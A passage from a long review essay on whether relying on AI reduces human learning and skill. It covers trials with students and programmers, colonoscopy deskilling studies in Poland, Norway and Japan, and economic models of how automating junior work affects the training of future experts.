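The Minnesota trial of about 100 law students, which showed gains in speed and quality, also tested what the students had learned. Students first summarised legal sources on an unfamiliar subject, some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and some without. All of them then applied the law to a problem without AI. The group that had used AI earlier did better, according to the abstract quoted by the blog Centennial Man (2026), although the researchers had predicted that this group would understand the law less well.

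The result may differ from the Trio trial's because AI helped with one step and the researchers tested the next. A good summary is useful study material, and the students still had to work out for themselves how the law applied. This trial doesn't show that they became better at summarising legal sources without AI. The researchers acknowledge in Leiter Reports (2026) that the good result may be partly because the students were given the sources and told how to use AI, which a partner at a law firm doesn't usually do for an associate.

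In the last part of the trial, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Some of this is probably chance, since a memo that got a lucky high mark the first time is likely to get a lower one the second time. But a strong student can also accept an AI suggestion that makes a good argument worse.

Fan reviews several other trials, which also found both gains and losses. In a trial with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people and found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly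 among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Participants in both studies chose what to ask for.

Kumar and colleagues reversed the usual roles by having 968 participants practise empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided their attempts. The participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Chess players have used computers in a similar way for decades, playing against the computer but still finding their own moves. Yao cites a study in which this kind of training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

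### Withholding the answer is not enough

If finished answers are what reduce learning, the obvious remedy is an assistant that withholds them. *AI Cosmos* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University, describes two trials that compared different assistants built on the same model. In the programming trial, 54 students, mostly in their first year at university, learned algorithms in two sessions. One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second used a chatbot that acted as a teacher and withheld complete solutions. The third used the team's system, AI Cosmos, which also withheld complete solutions but let students write, run and fix code inside the lesson.

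A week later, the students tried two new problems. The AI Cosmos group averaged 68 out of 100, the ordinary chatbot group 61.5 and the teacher group 49.8. With so few students, differences this large could be chance (p = 0.20). Experts who didn't know which group each student was in also judged whether each program properly implemented the intended algorithm. On average, students in the AI Cosmos group did this on 1.11 of the two problems, compared with 0.76 in the ordinary chatbot group and 0.50 in the teacher group. Only the difference between the AI Cosmos and teacher groups was clearly larger than chance would explain.

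The teacher chatbot's poor showing doesn't fit the idea that restricting answers is enough to protect learning. A student who gets only verbal guidance may never get far enough to see a working solution. Another trial in Fan's review points the same way. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of feedback on their work, and those who got only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work, and a mixture of the two worked best. (This trial measured revision, which isn't the same as learning.)

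Students who used the ordinary chatbot may also have done well because of how the course was designed. Each lesson had three problems, and students had to solve the third on their own and get full marks before moving on. So even a student who had let the chatbot solve the first problem had to produce a solution later that day. The pupils in Turkey had no such requirement until the exam.

In the other trial, 111 students prepared for bar-exam questions. Scores rose by 15.7 points with the ordinary chatbot, 18.5 with the teacher and 22.8 with AI Cosmos, which this time used several AI characters in different roles. The advantage of AI Cosmos over the ordinary chatbot was statistically significant. It looked larger on multiple-choice questions than on written answers, but that difference could be chance. All three groups typed about the same amount, but AI Cosmos students had 1.7 times as many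 exchanges. In a follow-up four weeks later, the overall advantage had shrunk to about 4 points, but there were only 18 students per group, too few to tell whether any of it remained.

The developers of AI Cosmos ran both trials. Neither trial had a group without AI, so the results show which assistant helped students learn more, but not whether any of them worked better than studying alone. The programming trial recruited 140 students, but only 100 took the first test and 54 finished, although some of those who left were already too advanced for the course.

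### Competitors and junior developers

All these trials lasted hours or weeks. Yao instead followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and competitions, from 2018 to 2025. Users can use AI when they practise there. Some also reached the finals of two elite competitions, one for university teams and one for school pupils, which ban AI in the finals and qualifying rounds.

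The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for practice that resembled AI use, with more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users who hadn't reached either competition, those whose practice fit this pattern more closely by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain of about 300. Among finalists, practice style made no clear difference to ratings.

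The result reversed for newer competitors at the university finals. Those who had shifted further towards AI-like practice were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more for a shift of one standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that people who have AI do the practice for them fall behind and fail to qualify for contests where they can't use it, while people who use AI for hints and explanations but still do the practice get better.

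The data only loosely support this account, though it is sensible. The change in practice style doesn't coincide with the release of AI tools. Users who joined before those tools existed practised in much the same way as later users did at the same stage of their careers. The difference was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to get the answer right first time. The measure may therefore reflect changing habits as much as AI use. University teams also have coaches, who could improve both practice and results. The finding about the finals is based on 67 newer competitors.

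Interviews give a better idea of how beginners try to handle this problem at work. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Their decision to use AI depended mostly on whether they could check the result, and less on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

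Someone who follows this rule does unfamiliar work by hand and so still learns from it. The rule is harder to follow for a junior whose team sets deadlines assuming that everyone uses AI. Bastos and Ribeiro also see a problem with the rule, since shallow learning with AI makes it harder to acquire the judgment that checking requires. The participants thought several habits protected them, such as reviewing code before accepting it, asking for explanations and practising without AI outside work. But these are self-reports from people who tended to deny that they depended on AI, and nobody tested what they could do without it.

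### Who produces and checks the answer

The best explanation for these results is that people learn less when they no longer have to produce an answer and find out whether it is right. Pupils learned less when a chatbot could give them solutions, but not when it gave them hints. The programmers who asked about concepts wrote and fixed their own code. The law students had help with the summary but had to apply the law alone, and the chess players had to find their own moves.

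Some cases show that people can learn without doing every part of a task themselves. The two programmers who questioned AI's code until they understood it did very well, which suggests that checking an answer carefully can partly replace producing it. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, participants learned a lot by producing the answers while AI did much of the checking. But the Trio learners who had AI check their code learned the least. This may be because they also had AI correct the mistakes, whereas people practising a conversation have to use the advice in their own next attempt.

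This favours trying a problem before asking AI about it, asking for a hint or an explanation before a solution, and running the code oneself. If AI has already written the solution, the user can still predict what it will do, change something and see whether the prediction was right. The Minnesota researchers similarly advise lawyers to use AI mainly where they can assess and explain the output independently, and only for narrow, well-defined parts of a project (Minnesota Law, 2026).

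The evidence is good enough to justify these habits, which take little effort, but it doesn't establish the cause. As Fan points out, researchers have randomly assigned types of assistant, but never whether people do the thinking themselves. A pupil given hints can click through them without trying to solve anything, and a programmer given a complete solution can study it closely. Most of the evidence about what people did comes from comparing those who chose to think with those who chose not to.

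A better trial would control this directly by splitting people into three groups. The first would have to submit an attempt before AI responded. The second would get AI's solution at once but have to find an error planted in it, and the third would just get the solution. If everyone worked for the same number of hours, rather than completing the same number of tasks, the trial would also address Goedecke's point that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall by finishing more of them.

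The larger gap in the evidence is about long-term effects. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks. Barcaui, whose trial Fan also reviews, gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The longest of the trials with professionals, described in the newsletter The Signal, followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. On a later task without AI, junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did very well and more did badly. AI may have helped some juniors learn and done the work for others, but the trial can't show which juniors used it in which way.

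The longer-term evidence doesn't come from experiments. Fan describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones, as one would expect if many were having AI do the work.

No trial discussed here followed new professionals through the years when they learn to choose problems and judge results, and none tested people who had learned their job with agents that do most of the coding. To fill that gap, Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to regular tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. An employer that already logs its agents' work could start with its next group of new staff,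 if it were willing to let some of them work more slowly for a year.

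## Do trained experts lose skill when AI does part of their work?

Learners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill, but Bainbridge argued that even trained operators of automated plants could lose theirs through lack of practice. The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. They are easy to switch off, so researchers can check how well doctors do without them.

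### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors who had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their four centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

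The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

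The study measured experienced doctors doing real work, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI. Some or all of the drop could therefore have been caused by something else that changed between the two periods.

### What else changed that winter

The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. This could have lowered detection, because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but only crudely for the reason for each patient's visit, which was unknown for 37% of them.

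The doctors also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busy doctors may inspect the bowel less thoroughly, but the study has no data on how long the examinations took. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, so the patients may have differed too.

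Detection rates on days with AI give some reason to suspect these other changes. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomized trial, the same system had raised detection by about a fifth. If AI had been the only change and had helped as much as it did in that trial, the rate should have risen to about 34%. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because different patients or a heavier workload would lower detection on days with and without AI, but so would a habit of looking less carefully that carried over to days with AI.

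Chance may also have played a part. The detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre where it had been highest before AI, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the centre where it had been lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it explains the overall drop only if the centres' combined rate was high by chance in the first period. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

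*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, calls the study a contested first signal, partly because two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced ones, did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they are so rare that the data are compatible with either a drop or a rise of nearly half.

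### Norway and Japan found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure Norway's national registry uses because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

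| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps more often while they had it. The researchers had expected a lasting gain but did not find one. The group's detection rate was higher after the AI period than before it, but the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each one. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often after the AI period than before it, and three found them less often.

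This trial doesn't support the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%. A relative drop as large as the Polish one would have lowered their rate to about 22%, just below that range, but a smaller loss remains possible.

The two studies tested slightly different things, however. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking AI away altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid it little attention, they would have had little chance to become dependent on it. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it would have missed any loss of skill at finding smaller ones.

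A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, and it didn't find a decline either. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to the same number without it, on matched patients. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found many adenomas at the start improved further, and the others showed no clear change. If alternating between working with and without AI were enough to cause the Polish drop, a similar drop should have appeared here.

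But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The study also covered a single hospital, and its authors included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern about the Japanese data. Without AI, doctors found large adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, the share of colonoscopies with at least one adenoma is a flawed measure of skill, because a tiny growth counts as much as a dangerous one.

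### Doctors who learned with AI

Another Polish study found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better at colonoscopies without AI than doctors who had trained without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors from each group, all of whom had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They looked at each doctor's first 1,000 independent colonoscopies without AI.

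The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to inspect the bowel carefully because of the frequent alerts, including the false ones. This would fit the trials with learners, who did well if they still had to check the answer themselves. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer over the inspection, although inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

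The study included many patients but compared only three doctors with three others. If doctors' true detection rates typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points, two groups of three doctors with identical training would differ by at least 5 points about one time in five. The trainees also had various mentors, and nobody recorded how good each trainee was during training. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI improves training, though it gives no sign that AI harms it. It also doesn't contradict the other Polish study, because a tool can help beginners form a habit that experts already have and may lose.

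### Accountants, pilots and radiologists

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used software to do part of their work for more than ten years, much longer than the few months the Polish doctors had used AI. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that when the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software was conventional accounting automation, not AI, but that hardly matters here because the accountants lost skill through lack of practice.

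This is a case study, so it can show that a loss occurred but not how common or large such losses are. Over a decade, some staff may also have joined after the software arrived and never learned the tasks. Still, it is better evidence of lost ability than the drop in colonoscopy, because distraction can cause an accountant to make mistakes but not to forget the steps of a procedure.

Pilots are another common comparison. In a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They think this can be harmless if hospitals manage it well, as with calculators and autopilot. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann that measured how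 pilots flew. Manual flying depends on fine motor control, though, so the skill may fade differently from the ability to recognise a growth or a faulty analysis.

Most of the evidence from radiology concerns AI misleading people while they use it, rather than loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that readers of medical images became much less accurate when AI gave them a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Those experiments don't show how well the readers would interpret an image alone after months of using AI. Of the nine main studies that Sánchez assessed, only the one by Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI.

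The remaining evidence is self-reported. Some of the Anthropic staff interviewed in 2025 said their coding skills were fading, but nobody tested them. In a 2026 survey of American health workers that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These answers show that the worry is widespread, but they don't measure skill loss. People may overestimate or underestimate how much skill they have lost, just as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

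The clearest skill losses are among people who had largely stopped doing a task by hand, while the evidence is mixed for people who kept practising between sessions with AI. This pattern is consistent with skills fading mainly from disuse, but too few professions have been studied to be confident in it.

### What a drop in performance could mean

If AI did cause the drop in Poland, the doctors may have lost some of their *ability* and failed to recognise adenomas they were looking at. They may have paid less *attention* when AI was off because they had become used to waiting for an alert. Or they may have lost *confidence* and dismissed something odd because no box appeared around it. The remedy depends on the cause, since lost ability calls for more practice, while a doctor whose attention has slipped may only need a reminder that the system is off.

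Lost ability seems the least likely explanation for a change this fast. The doctors did about 42 colonoscopies each without AI in the first period and 34 in the second, not counting the 400 that the researchers left out. They also did about 39 each with AI. They were therefore still getting most of their usual practice without AI, and a few dozen procedures with it seem unlikely to erase an ability built over thousands.

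Attention can change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI to help. Romańczyk also named overreliance as a likely cause, according to Fortune (2025). Effort can change quickly too. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved problems with AI skipped more problems after losing access to it than people who had never had it. But none of these experiments followed experts through months of normal work.

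Different tests could distinguish the three:

| Explanation | Test with full attention | Routine work without AI | Unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Still worse | Looks in the right places but misses growths | Harder to tell growths from healthy tissue |
| Lower attention | As good as before | Looks at less of the bowel, or more quickly | No particular change |
| Lost confidence | May still be worse | Looks as carefully as before | Dismisses more of them |

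A test with recorded images could separate lost ability from lost confidence. Suppose a doctor used to flag 80% of images with a growth and 10% of healthy ones, and now flags only 70% of those with a growth. A doctor who has merely become more hesitant should flag fewer healthy images as well. Psychologists measure how well someone can tell the two kinds apart, regardless of how cautious they are, with:

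d′ = z(share of growths flagged) − z(share of healthy images flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The doctor's original d′ was 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If the doctor now flags about 5.5% of healthy images, d′ is still 2.12, so only the doctor's caution has changed. If the doctor still flags 10% of them, d′ has fallen to about 1.81, and the doctor has become worse at telling growths from healthy tissue.

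### A trial that could settle it

Researchers would need a comparison group of doctors working without AI in the same months to establish that AI caused a drop. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing people after they have used AI, makes a similar point about the Polish study, whose before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. Researchers could randomly choose which clinics get AI now and which get it a year later. The clinics with AI would switch it off on random days, and the researchers would compare those days with the same period at the clinics still waiting. The season and national changes in workload would then affect both groups.

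Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works one period with AI and one without, in random order. That design needs fewer doctors, but a skill lost in the first period might still be missing in the second, which would make the loss look smaller. Introducing AI at some clinics later than at others avoids this problem. Each group would need about 820 colonoscopies done without AI to reliably detect a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more to allow for differences between doctors and clinics.

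Every doctor would also take the image test before getting AI and again some months later. On randomly chosen days without AI, some doctors would be reminded to search the whole bowel, while the researchers recorded eye movements and inspection times. If the reminder restored normal detection, inattention would be the likely cause of any decline. A final test after several weeks of unaided work would show how quickly any lost skill returns.

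The US Veterans Health Administration randomly gave AI to 42 of its facilities and compared them with 97 others, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell slightly at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But the study measured detection with AI available, so it can't show how well doctors would do without it. Its first author, Jason Dominitz, describes deskilling as an open question. The administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have none without AI to use for comparison.

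No one seems to have published a study of this kind on research scientists. The colonoscopy findings may not apply well to them, because the doctors still did about half their procedures without AI, whereas engineers at Anthropic now write very little code by hand. In that respect the engineers are more like the accountants. But a researcher who reads an agent's code closely still practises some of the judgment used in writing code.

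The same tests would work for research. A laboratory could give its staff analyses with planted errors, some with a warning to look carefully and some mixed into their ordinary work. It could record which files they open and how sure they are of each result, then repeat the test as they hand more work to AI agents. Someone who finds the errors only after a warning still has the skill but has stopped using it unprompted.

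## Who trains the next experts if AI does the juniors' tasks?

Newcomers to a profession can rarely afford to buy an expert's knowledge, so they work in exchange for it. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, that he once spent much of his time with a mentor finding typos. This wasn't what he wanted to learn, but he accepted the work in return for learning other things from the mentor. A junior lawyer who reviews contracts makes the same bargain. When AI can review contracts or find typos for almost nothing, juniors have less to offer in return for training.

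### Surgeons who no longer need a second pair of hands

Surgical residents (doctors training as surgeons) lost practice when surgeons began using robots, before the current AI systems existed. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so a resident has to take part. With a robot, a surgeon can control all the arms alone from a console. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), Beane describes residents who were lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Their supervisors knew that residents needed practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane found that residents got ten to twenty times less practice in robotic surgery than in open surgery.

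*Shadow Learning* (2018), a paper by Beane, combines two years of observation at five sites with interviews at 13 other teaching hospitals. Only a minority of residents became competent with surgical robots, mostly by bending the rules. These residents specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed outside the operating room, and operated with little supervision. Some urology residents sought out departments whose surgeons knew less about robots than they did and so would let them operate.

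Observation and interviews are better evidence of how residents lost practice than of how much skill the profession lost. The expert surgeon also still performed the operation, but the robot let them do it without a junior, as a coding agent lets a researcher work without the assistant they used to need.

Junior staff can lose practice even when they keep their jobs. Beane describes an investment bank, studied by Callen Anthony, where junior analysts pulled reports from automated systems and senior partners interpreted the reports without them. One group ignored this division of labour and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to value a company. The group also found that the bank's software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

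### Ide's model of mentors and novices

If the best experts need fewer juniors, the next generation may have to learn from weaker ones. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model of this, which a 2026 revision develops further. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert's project contains N units of routine work. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, one unit each, so every working expert hires N − I novices. An expert with skill q produces:

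output = q × m^I × h^(N−I)

Here m is how well machines do a unit of routine work, h is how well novices do it, and m is greater than h.

Novices learn by watching how the expert turns their work into a finished product, and they end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. There are as many novices as experts, but each project needs more than one novice, so only the best experts get any. In Ide's numerical example, N is 2.7 and I is 1. Each working expert hires 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts (1/1.7) train the whole next generation. The other 41% train nobody, and average skill rises. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of:

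(N − I)^θ

The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide sets θ at 0.5, so output grows by 30% per period.

Now suppose that machines take over another half unit of routine work. Output rises immediately, partly because machines do this work better than novices. Each expert also needs only 1.2 novices now, which frees some for experts who previously had none. But the best 83% of experts now train the next generation, instead of the best 59%. More novices learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves, and growth falls to about 10% a period. If D is the amount of newly automated work and t is the number of periods since the change, output compared with no change is:

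(m/h)^D × (1 − D/(N−I))^(−(1−θ)) × (1 − D/(N−I))^(θt)

The first two terms are the immediate gains, and the third is the growing loss from weaker mentoring. With machines twice as good as novices at routine work, Ide's example gives:

| Periods after the change | Output compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68x |
| 1 | 1.41x |
| 2 | 1.19x |
| 3 | 1.00x |
| 4 | 0.84x |

Ide's discount rate suggests that each period lasts about ten years, so the gain would take roughly thirty years to disappear. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't describe a real economy. Every novice in the example still has a job, so counts of junior jobs would show no problem.

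In the 2025 version of the paper, Ide roughly estimates the effect on US growth, assuming that 65% of growth comes from passing on experts' unwritten knowledge and that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would then lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35 points. With 30% automated, output would be around 7% higher after ten years than without the automation, but almost 20% lower after a century.

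Ide says this is not a forecast. The calculation leaves out new kinds of junior work and any help AI gives to innovation. The result also depends heavily on the 65% share of growth attributed to passing on knowledge. If that share were a third, the same formula would give a loss of 0.09 points instead of 0.35.

There is better evidence that it matters whom juniors learn from. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues, who studied a large company that closed its offices and later called people back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. Neither study is about AI, but both support the idea that a worse first job can affect someone's skills for years.

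### When automation does no harm

Ide's main model assumes that every routine task gives a novice the same insight into the expert's work. In an extension, some tasks teach nothing, and automating those raises output without harming the next generation. Maintaining job spreadsheets by hand, as the AI researcher mentioned earlier did, is probably such a task. But employers decide what to automate by comparing costs, and the cheapest task to automate may also be one that teaches a lot. In the 2025 version, Ide argues that firms will therefore still automate too much if any of the tasks AI can do has value for learning.

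Automation can even help novices if it lets good experts take on more work. Suppose a senior researcher runs three projects with two juniors each, and AI reduces each project's need to one junior. If AI also saves the senior enough time to run seven projects, the senior will train seven juniors instead of six. If the senior can run only five projects, the number of juniors falls to five. Ide shows that the outcome depends on how much supervision time machines save, which is little if the juniors' remaining work takes up most of the expert's attention.

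New technology can also create junior work. Spreadsheets replaced clerks who did arithmetic but created new tasks for junior analysts, such as cleaning data and checking formulas. In Ide's model, new tasks of this kind raise output immediately and speed up growth, because the best experts hire more novices.

### Why employers train too few people

An employer that trains a junior pays most of the cost but gets only part of the benefit. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can then hire the person. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that juniors' routine work used to offset the cost of training them. A law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, which covered the associate's salary while they learned.

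Suppose a junior costs a firm $150,000 a year in salary and partners' time, and brings in $170,000. If AI then lowers the price of the junior's work so that it brings in only $50,000, three years of training cost the firm a net $300,000. The training may add $1 million to what the junior produces over a career, but much of that will go to the junior as higher pay, or to the next employer. The firm may sensibly decide not to hire, even though the training is worth far more than it costs.

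Juniors could in principle make up the difference themselves, but their wages can't fall below zero, and banks won't accept future expertise as security for a loan. In Ide's model, firms automate too much because novices can't pay to work for the best experts, though they would be willing to, so those experts ignore part of the value of the training they provide. In Emanuel and colleagues' study, rivals were more likely to hire away the engineers who had learned from experienced colleagues, which illustrates Becker's point.

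Employers still have some reason to train people. Many juniors stay, and a firm that can't find experienced staff has to train its own. But each firm can hope that others will do the training. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that this matters more with AI than with earlier machines. Cash machines and office software replaced particular tasks but left other ways into the occupation, whereas companies often use AI for the work that beginners learn from.

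### How long an apprenticeship stays profitable

AI can also make trained people more valuable, which gives experts more reason to train them. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects using the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make it disappear.

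A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A junior can leave at any time and earn money from what they already know. The expert therefore teaches gradually, so that waiting for the rest of the training is always worth as much as leaving. If a trained lawyer produces Y a year, the interest rate is r and training lasts T years, the junior has to start with an output of Y × e^(−rT). The expert keeps what the junior produces during training, which is worth this much at the start:

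T × Y × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T is 1/r. The junior then starts at Y/e, about 37% of a trained lawyer's output. If AI can already do work at that level, the first part of the apprenticeship no longer earns anything.

For example, suppose that a trained lawyer produces 100 and that r is 20%, so training originally lasts five years. If work no better than AI's earns nothing and better work keeps its price, the result is:

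| AI alone produces | Trained lawyer produces | Ratio | Length of training | Expert's gain compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.0 | 5 years | Unchanged |
| 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | 17% lower |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 51% lower |
| 60 | 200 | 3.3 | 5 years | 100% higher |

In the last row, AI has doubled what a trained lawyer can do, which more than makes up for the routine work it has taken over. In the second and third rows, the expert still gains something from training a junior, but it may not be enough to make up for the cost of hiring them and the time spent teaching them. A ratio below e therefore suggests that apprenticeship is at risk, but doesn't prove that it will end.

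Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that companies could estimate the ratio by comparing the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of AI alone. This would be hard in AI research, because it can take years to see how valuable a senior researcher's choice of problems was.

### Two possible futures with the same technology

Garicano and Rayo consider one expert and one novice at a time. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy in which workers learn from the tasks they do and later become managers. Managers use AI to create new tasks, while firms use it to automate existing ones, so cheaper AI takes away some of the work that juniors learn from and also helps managers create more of it.

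If people can learn a lot at work, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, juniors learn a great deal and become skilled managers, who create many new tasks for the next juniors. In the other, firms automate most or all junior work, so few people become skilled enough to create new tasks and the next juniors have little to learn from. Cheaper AI makes the economy better off in the first state, but in the second it can lead to what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap, where nobody learns on the job.

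Firms make about the same profit in both states, so they have little reason to prefer the one with more learning. Workers bear nearly all the loss from the state with less learning. A junior can't solve this by accepting lower pay, as they might with one employer, because one person's wage is too small to change how much a firm automates. Where people learn little at work, the model has only one outcome, so there is no trap, but it can't show which of these cases describes the economy of 2026.

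A model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) also has more than one possible outcome, but its loss comes through shared knowledge. As Afrouzi and colleagues describe it, general knowledge is a public good, so everyone can use it whether or not they helped produce it. People therefore have too little reason to add to it, and AI agents can cause human knowledge to stop accumulating. In AI research, this could happen if people stopped working out why experiments fail and so had nothing to pass on to colleagues, even if their own experiments worked sooner.

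### What has happened to junior hiring

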